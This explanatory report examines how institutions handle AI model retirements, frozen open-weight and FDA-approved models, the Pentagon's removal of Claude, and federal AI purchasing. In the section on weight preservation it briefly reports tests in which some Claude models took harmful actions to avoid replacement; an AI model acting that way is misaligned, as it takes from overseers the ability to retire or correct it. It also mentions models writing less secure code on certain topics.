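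Another developer threatened to move to Mistral or to a Chinese or open-source model. Kim's data suggest that few people follow through on such threats, but the data end in September, so they don't cover how many customers left or how many applications broke in October. By 18 November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included the October models.

The list already included the next retirements, with GPT-5 and o3 due to shut down on 11 December, and GPT-4.1 and the remaining text versions of GPT-4o on 14 January. OpenAI also set 30 November as the closing date for its Evals service, where customers could store and run tests of their models, and for its storage of customers' prompts. Customers who used both had to move their tests and prompts by then, 11 days before GPT-5 shuts down. The timing is awkward because a team needs its tests and prompts to check a replacement model.

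### Keeping the weights is not the same as keeping the service

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but does not commit to acting on them. Anthropic made these commitments partly because users value particular models and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It also cited tests with fictional scenarios in which some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. The reason Anthropic calls most speculative is that models might have interests of their own.

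The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but also wanted some continued access to old models. Anthropic has since provided this for Claude Opus 3. The model officially retired on 5 January 2026 but remains available to paying users of the Claude app, and through the API on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, and says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

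Most customers and researchers, then, still can't use a preserved model. A scientist can't repeat an experiment on a retired version. If a newer version gives a different result, the scientist can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for saved outputs and benchmark data from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had been shut down two years earlier. A hospital investigating an old decision made with a retired model could read its logs, but it couldn't test what the model would have done if one detail of the case had been different.

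### Is forced retirement good for institutions?

The main argument for retiring models is that no hosted version can become permanent. The US government still runs critical systems that are decades old, while even GPT-4's June 2023 version lasted only a little over three years. An institution that has to replace its model every year or two has a reason to keep its tests and prompts in order. It also can't keep using a version with known faults just because nobody wants to do the work of replacing it.

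Kim's results weaken this argument, because projects that had been through one retirement were no more likely to meet the next deadline. They had practice in repairing applications, but apparently not in planning ahead. An institution could do better, but only if it makes someone responsible for that planning.

The main argument against forced retirement is that it makes institutions adopt a poorly tested replacement on the provider's schedule. A hospital that needs 1,000 hours of human judgement to rule out rare failures in a new model would need three people working full time to finish in 60 days, since each person works about 340 hours in that period (42 working days). If the hospital must also repeat a safety approval that takes longer than 60 days, it has to stop using the tool or run a model it has not approved.

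Sometimes customers can't use the recommended replacement. The developer of a family wellness app wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that all processing had to stay in Canada, but Google seemed to offer the newer models only through global, US and EU locations.

Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, because so few customers leave after a retirement. Kim overlooks the computing capacity that old models occupy, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring them. Still, a provider could announce a firm retirement date a year ahead without serving the model for longer. It could announce this date when releasing the model, and institutions could schedule their testing and approvals around it.

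Forced retirement also changes the economics of moving to a guaranteed-safe component. Normally the institution compares the gain with the full switching cost, because it could keep its current model and pay nothing. When the provider retires that model, the institution has to pay for some move anyway. Let $S_c$ be the cost of moving to the component and $S_m$ the cost of moving to the next ordinary model. The component is then worth choosing when

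$$gT > S_c - S_m,$$

where $g$ is its monthly advantage over the next model and $T$ the number of months for which it will last. If $S_c$ is 400,000, $S_m$ is 150,000 and $g$ is 30,000, the component pays for itself in a little over eight months instead of thirteen. But the institution can take advantage of this only if the component is nearly ready when the notice arrives, since few institutions could write a specification and install a new system in 60 days.

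Some customers can avoid the deadline. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its public shutdown, and an institution that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider to retire it. Both options give an institution time to test a replacement properly, but also let it put off switching indefinitely.

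## Which deployed models stay unchanged for years?

An institution can keep one model version for years by running an open-weight model on its own machines or by buying a product whose model a regulator has approved in a fixed form, as with many AI medical devices. AI providers' retirement schedules don't apply in either case, though a device manufacturer can still stop supporting its product.

### Old open-weight models stay in use

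A company that runs downloaded weights pays the developer nothing and sends it no requests, so outsiders can rarely tell which version it uses. Companies that rent an open-weight model from a host are easier to observe. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests from the last three months of 2025 on AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes customers' requests among them. About 89% of the requests came from within China.

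Older versions stayed in use alongside newer ones. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which the study counts together, received 32% of requests across the 16 model families it compares, more than the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B was still among the more heavily used models, although Alibaba had released its successor, Qwen3, that April.

Li and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with inertia but does not establish it. To show that customers are slow to switch, they would have to follow the same customers after each release, because a quarterly total would include both versions even if every customer switched halfway through the quarter. A mid-quarter switch can't explain the continued use of Qwen2.5-72B, which had been out of date for months, but its users may have kept it because it was good enough. Li and colleagues suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a company's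 own tests and the company has tuned its prompts and costs.

A host can drop an open-weight model, much as a provider can retire its own, but the customer then has more options because other hosts can serve the same weights. Of the 29 hosts on AI Ping, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Applications that use Anthropic's request format have fewer hosts to choose from. On average, about 12 of the 18 hosts tested accepted requests for a given model in OpenAI's format, and fewer than four accepted Anthropic's.

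A model may behave differently on two hosts even if both offer it under the same name. Hosts may compress the weights to save money, add safety filters, alter prompts or set lower limits on input length. An institution can be sure its version stays fixed only if it holds the weights and controls the software that runs them.

### Would Chinese models take years to remove?

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that cheap foreign technology spreads until removing it "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars".

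US lawmakers investigated three companies that use Chinese AI models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least \$5,000 to run.

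DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. It estimated that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

The chairmen base their claim that removal takes years on hardware from Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI. American telephone companies kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later spent \$5 billion to "rip and replace" it. Replacing a model mostly involves changing and testing software, which doesn't require sending crews to telephone masts. The chairmen write that replacing products derived from a Chinese model can take "months of work". Their AI examples are also too recent to show that models stay in place for years. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Airbnb launched its customer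 service agent in 2025 and Anysphere released Composer 2 the following spring.

The chairmen argue more convincingly that the models are hard to find. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without knowing where the model came from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Download counts don't show how many of those models are in use, or where. A company with good records might remove its Chinese models in months, but removing them from the whole economy could take years because nobody has a list of them. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains.

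They also worry that terms will change. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. IANS points out that a company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it even if the terms for newer versions change. Such restrictions would mainly hurt companies that want to upgrade.

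The three companies did not immediately respond when Smalley asked them for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). In August, after the committees wrote to DoorDash, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (Global Times, 2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the request politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts' objection is unrelated to how long removal would take. DoorDash's own estimate is a stronger reply to the chairmen.

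### How the FDA approves a model that will change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer that makes a significant change generally has to file a new submission.

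A law passed in 2022 lets manufacturers avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials described three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the results that the update must achieve.
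3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

A manufacturer can then make a change without further review if the plan lists it and the updated model passes the protocol's tests. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the model to a subgroup of the patients it is already used for. The device's intended use must stay the same.

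The officials gave the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. The plan lets the manufacturer make the system faster as long as its accuracy does not fall below a set level. The manufacturer can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

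One example is Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under Fibresolve's plan. The retrained model had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out, and it had to do at least as well as the old version for particular groups of patients.

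Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA did not finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may rise. Manufacturers of the other 751 devices can still make minor changes freely and submit larger ones for review.

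### What does a change outside the plan cost?

The fee depends on the type of submission. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, lists these rates for the 2027 fiscal year:

| Submission | When a manufacturer uses it | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | \$28,653 | \$7,163 |
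| 180-day supplement | A significant change to a high-risk device | \$95,510 | \$23,878 |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | \$191,020 | \$47,755 |

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The fee for a submission would be about \$143 per hospital for a manufacturer with 200 hospital customers, so it should rarely stop a worthwhile update by itself. Testing and months of delay probably cost more. A manufacturer may therefore save small improvements for one large update, or leave a working model unchanged.

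Replacing a whole model is harder to fit into a predetermined change control plan than retraining it. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. A review of the rules for diagnostic sensors, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, says that such a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

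So far this kind of freezing applies to narrow systems, such as those that read scans, not to general language models. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate such devices, and it has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The US legal definition of a medical device excludes software for hospital administration and some software that advises clinicians. A tool that drafts billing letters would normally need no approval, so the hospital can change its model whenever it chooses or whenever the provider requires it.

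### Frozen and served models compared

| | Open weights on the owner's machines | Approved medical model | Model served by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeating an old result** | Possible if the owner keeps the weights, software and settings | Possible if the manufacturer keeps each version | Usually impossible after retirement |
| **Security fixes** | The owner must make them | The manufacturer must make them | The provider makes them, sometimes without notice |
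| **Known flaws** | Remain until the owner acts | Remain until an update, which may need review | May go in the next version, which may add new ones |
| **Bargaining power** | Strong for this version, weak for the next | Limited, because rivals need their own authorisation | Depends on how easily the customer can leave |
| **Later replacement** | At any time, with no deadline | At any time, but only by another authorised device | Forced at each retirement |

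The clearest advantage of freezing a model is reproducibility, because a hospital that still has the weights can rerun an old case. The hospital can also test a frozen model for longer, and the results still apply after a provider releases a new version.

Security is the clearest disadvantage of leaving a model unchanged. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats the model can keep using it until the owner adds a filter or retrains the model. If the weights are public, the attacker can also practise on a private copy. Manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet must have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, which gives those devices some protection. An ordinary company running an open-weight model may have no such plan.

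Some flaws are hard to notice without a targeted test. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that keeps using such a model also keeps the flaw, but can check for it once it knows the flaw exists.

Open weights strengthen a customer's bargaining position even when the customer rents the model, because hosts compete on price. Li and colleagues estimate that choosing among hosts would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, compared with the official price. They did not check whether the cheaper hosts' answers were as good, and several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping.

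Freezing a model has mixed effects on a later move to a guaranteed-safe component. The owner can keep the frozen model without paying anything, so the component loses the relative cost advantage it has when a provider forces a move. But the owner can also wait until the component is ready, then run it alongside the old model until they trust it.

### Are frozen models the new mainframes?

As with old government software, nothing forces the owner of a frozen model to replace it. The staff who chose the model may leave, other programs may come to depend on its quirks, and ten years later everyone may have forgotten which tests it passed.

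However, mainframes are hard to replace largely because rules have built up inside their programs. A frozen model's weights don't change, so institutions put new rules outside the model, in prompts, ordinary code and office procedures, which staff can still read.

What the model itself has learned is harder to recover. A programmer who knows COBOL can work out how an old program calculates a tax, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Fine-tuning makes this worse because it puts an institution's own rules into the weights. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 past claims and later deletes them for privacy reasons, it can't train a replacement on the same examples. It could train the replacement on the old model's answers to new claims, but that would copy the old model's mistakes too.

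Approved medical models are easier to replace in this respect, because the manufacturer must state the device's purpose and show how well it performs. The maker of a guaranteed-safe component would therefore know what to match, though it would still need its own authorisation.

Language models are too new to test the comparison directly. Qwen2.5-72B was little more than a year old when Li and colleagues observed it, while the old federal systems have run for decades. DoorDash's estimates are some of the best evidence so far. The company could keep any of its downloaded models indefinitely, but it expects to need six months to replace one and almost no time to replace most of the others. The one that would take six months is part of a larger system, which suggests that what a company builds around a model matters more than whether anyone can force the company to give it up.

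## What did it take to remove Claude from the US military?

DoorDash's six months is an estimate, but the US military has actually replaced an embedded model. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff to remove all of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. The removal took about seven months, roughly a month longer than the order allowed.

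### How Claude reached the classified networks

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude inside the secure networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers.

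The government approved the company as well as the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to \$200 million.

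Once Anthropic had given the department or its contractor a copy of the model, Anthropic couldn't change the copy, switch it off or see what users typed. To upgrade, the department had to replace the whole model, and it tested each new version before allowing operational use. Claude on these networks was therefore closer to a frozen model than to one served over the internet. It would keep working after the deadline unless the department or its contractors removed it.

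Accounts differ on what Claude did for the US military. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent. She said it summarised information and had no connection to weapons. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes wider use, including agents that sifted large amounts of data, and says Claude supported US operations in the war with Iran. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

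### Why did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

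The Pentagon's main argument was that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. That would be a serious problem during an operation. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

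Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never objected to particular military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

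On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either treat the company as a threat to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the classified networks. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The California ruling dates the removal order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March. The 180-day removal period therefore ended on 1 or 2 September.

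### Two courts reached opposite conclusions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). On 26 March a judge in California temporarily blocked one designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other, partly because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. With one designation still in force, the removal went ahead.

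On 27 August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

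The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, instead upheld the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use presented a national security risk covered by the law. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also rejected the claim that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech, attributing it to the company's refusal of contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

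Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest the law was aimed at different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

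At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the government might worry that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every unverified model, including those that replaced Claude. A guaranteed-safe component might reduce that worry, but a proof about its behaviour would not settle whether the supplier or the military decides what it may be used for.

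### How accurate were the forecasts?

People who knew the military's systems disagreed widely about how long the removal would take:

| Source | When | Forecast or result |
|---|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir | March | "It's simple to swap out the models" |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Soon after the order | Certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one |
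| The removal order | 5 or 6 March | Finished within 180 days |
| Emil Michael | 10 September | About 90% moved, with the rest due by the end of the month |
| The Pentagon | October | Use of Claude has ended |

Three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The source close to Palantir may still have been right about installing a model.

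If Michael's figure is right, most of the work took less time than Saunders forecast. One possible reason is that Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, while a new model inside a platform the military has already approved may need a smaller review. The department's leaders may also have sped up the reviews, or accepted more risk, because they wanted Claude gone.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not report whether Michael's 90% figure refers to systems, users or amount of use. If the department moved the easy applications first, the last 10% could contain much of the difficult work. The department had already missed the deadline by eight or nine days when Michael gave the figure.

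Accounts conflict on whether Maven still used Claude in September. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but BBC sources said Claude was in Maven in late September. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that a Marine Corps colonel had said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

Maven has many users, and some may have moved later than others. The department might also have kept Claude installed as a backup after moving its regular work. Both explanations are guesses, and neither fits easily with Michael's claim that *all* the work had moved. Michael had an interest in reporting a quick success. It remains uncertain when Maven stopped using Claude.

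### What did the military have to rebuild?

Before removing Claude, the department had to find out where it was used, so it ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single model supplier for any part of its work, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*. Other contractors had built more around Claude.

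**The model.** Several companies were ready to supply a replacement, so the department did not have to develop one, but the replacements behaved differently from Claude. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These are opinions from a contractor who preferred Claude and an official who had written the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation. A comparison of error rates on the same military tasks would be more useful.

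Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir had good reason to work quickly, because its Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than \$1 billion. A small supplier with one government customer might have taken longer or given up.

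**Agents.** Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Experiments suggest that an agent's instructions and tools should mostly keep working after a change of model if the customer can export them. The Pentagon's developers may have had less to export, or no approved place to run it. In September, an official who used GenAI.mil said it still had no API access and users couldn't build agents on it. That official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, though much of the difference probably comes from the missing tools rather than the model.

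Whatever replaced Claude had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. But the department also had to test every new version of Claude, so some of this work would have come with the next upgrade anyway. Leaving Anthropic added only the tasks that an upgrade would not have required, such as vetting a new company, approving its hosting arrangements and connecting its model to existing systems.

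An official said that some staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, which was slower but still worked. Kahn was more concerned about staff who had a new model, because they might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The department was switching models in wartime, and Kahn expected the risk of trusting the machine too much to be slightly higher at first and greatest for the most experienced users.

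### Why some staff delayed

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which added to the work that someone would later have to redo. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline.

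That bet can be sensible for an individual team even if it is bad for the department. Let $S$ be the cost of moving now, $L$ the extra cost of starting late, and $p$ the chance that the order is withdrawn before the team has to move. Waiting is cheaper on average when

$$(1-p)(S+L) < S, \quad\text{or}\quad L < \frac{p}{1-p}\,S.$$

Suppose a move would take a team 300 hours, and the team thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the order will be withdrawn. The team should wait unless starting late would add more than 150 hours to the move.

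There was reason to think the order might not last. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Reuters found that contractors were considering whether to move fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

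The bet failed for military teams, but it may have worked better elsewhere in government, because Lin struck down the government-wide ban on 27 August, six months after Trump announced it. An institution that wants to replace a model should therefore expect some delay if staff think the decision is temporary, even if the engineering is easy.

Users also had little to gain from switching. By the rule from the first section, switching is worthwhile when the total gain $gT$ exceeds the cost $S$. Staff who thought Claude was the best model saw a negative $g$, so even reducing $S$ to zero would not have persuaded them to leave without a subsidy. Hegseth saw a gain in removing a supplier's restrictions, but the staff had to do the work. An order can make staff switch anyway, but it does not make them hurry.

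### Turning a model off is quicker than replacing it

Civilian agencies removed access much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a 2 March instruction to staff at the Department of Health and Human Services to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". By then, however, the department was already preparing to disable Claude.

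Any institution can block a website in a day, but the work that used it may then stop, slow down or return to spreadsheets. A fair measure of switching costs would therefore count the time until the replacement did the same work at least as well. Neither the quick civilian shutdowns nor Michael's 90% figure provides that measure.

The removal was also narrower than Hegseth's first announcement suggested. He had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers later told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers. They also said that the designation under that law did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley lists these statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain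 Risk "Designation"*, and notes that the department could still ban such use in other ways.

Code that Claude had written could therefore remain in military systems after the model was removed. Such code usually makes switching less difficult than a running model does, since programmers can read and test it. It may still contain Claude's mistakes or patterns typical of Claude, and a new coding agent has to work with it.

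### How far can other institutions rely on this case?

The Pentagon had unusual advantages. The president and the defence secretary had ordered the removal, the department had a very large budget, and OpenAI offered a replacement on the first day. The department also kept the old model running while it tested new ones. Even so, the move took about seven months. A hospital with a small technical team and no spare money might need longer to replace a model it used as widely.

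The department also faced obstacles that most institutions don't. Its classified networks need special approvals, some of its staff opposed the move, and it was at war. A company that uses Claude to answer customers' questions could probably switch much faster. Other institutions could take less or more than seven months.

It is also unclear how deeply the military depended on Claude. Kahn's description suggests that the model mostly worked beside existing software, and it had been on classified networks for only about 15 months when the removal began. That is long enough for people to build habits and workflows, but much shorter than the decades over which rules built up in government mainframes. The case is good evidence that a large institution can reverse a dependence of this age, but not that it could reverse one after ten years or remove a model that controlled weapons directly.

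The department has since tried to make the next switch easier. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The department now uses several suppliers, which should make any one of them easier to replace if the same applications can run on more than one model.

The Pentagon's biggest advantage in replacing Claude was a ready substitute, since OpenAI's models could read the same sort of instructions and do roughly the same jobs. A move to guaranteed-safe components would lack that advantage. The Pentagon would first have to specify each job, deciding, for example, exactly what makes an intelligence summary acceptable. If leaders ordered staff to remove the old model before anyone had written those specifications, many would have to do the jobs by hand.

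A buyer that can switch suppliers won't necessarily switch to something safer. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its model, partly because the model wasn't reliable enough for them, and the Pentagon left. OpenAI at first accepted broader terms, then added protections against domestic surveillance to its agreement after a backlash. Low switching costs give more power to whoever chooses the replacement, and that person may care more about control, speed or price than about proof of safety.

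## Does government buying entrench particular models?

The Pentagon had several suppliers to choose from when it removed Claude. Whether other agencies will have that choice depends partly on how governments buy AI. A purchase can entrench a supplier without anyone intending it. A very low first price brings in users before the agency knows what the product will cost later. Staff then learn the product, keep their files in it and arrange their work around it, while the supplier gains security approvals that its rivals may lack. When the contract ends, renewing it is easier than holding a new competition.

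### ChatGPT for a dollar

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In 2025 it began agreeing prices directly with technology companies under a programme called OneGov. That August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for \$1 per agency. Six days later it announced the same price for Claude, for all three branches of government, and it then agreed with Google on \$0.47 per agency for Gemini. Agencies had previously paid \$191 per user per year for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid \$191,000 a year.

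Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months for some government customers. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* predicted that once Copilot was part of daily work, agencies would have no real choice but to pay the renewal price.

Federal purchasing rules recognize the risk of "buying in," which means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss from later orders. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making the products available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. In August, a month before the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offers were due to expire, GSA had not published any renewal terms.

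Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told a webinar that the offers may not technically tie agencies to one product, but have already created "behavioral lock-in". She said she would "weep" if someone made her delete her Claude account with all its projects. Removing a tool may not stop people from using it. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

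### What happened when the offers ended?

OpenAI and Anthropic replaced the flat fee with a discount on usage. The third column comes from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list dated 25 November 2026 ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its name for AI):

| Supplier | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | \$1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
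| Anthropic | \$1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | \$0.47 per agency | \$0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

xAI and Perplexity also still charge less than a dollar per agency, until March 2027. Anthropic is on the list nine months after President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products.

As a rough example, an agency might have 10,000 staff who each send Claude Opus 5 about 20 requests on each of 250 working days. If a request costs 5.5 cents at list price, like the Tursio searches described earlier, the discount reduces it to 3.3 cents. The agency then pays \$165 per person a year, or \$1.65 million in total, for something that used to cost \$1. But \$165 is slightly less than agencies paid per user for ChatGPT before OneGov, so on these assumptions the price has returned to normal and the supplier isn't charging a premium for lock-in. Heavy use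 of agents could cost far more.

OpenAI's new agreement has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, according to GSA, so an agency can stop buying at any time. That is better for agencies than Tillipman feared, and competition between suppliers may be the reason. But the discount is a percentage, so agencies could pay more if OpenAI raises its list prices. GSA calls the pricing stable, but its announcement mentions no limit on such increases.

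GSA says its AI agreements saved \$1.4 billion and gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, a saving of roughly \$400 per person. If GSA measured this against normal licence prices, the figure is too high, because agencies probably wouldn't have bought 3.5 million licences at those prices. The number of employees with access also doesn't show how many use the tools or depend on them.

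### Security approval favours companies that already have it

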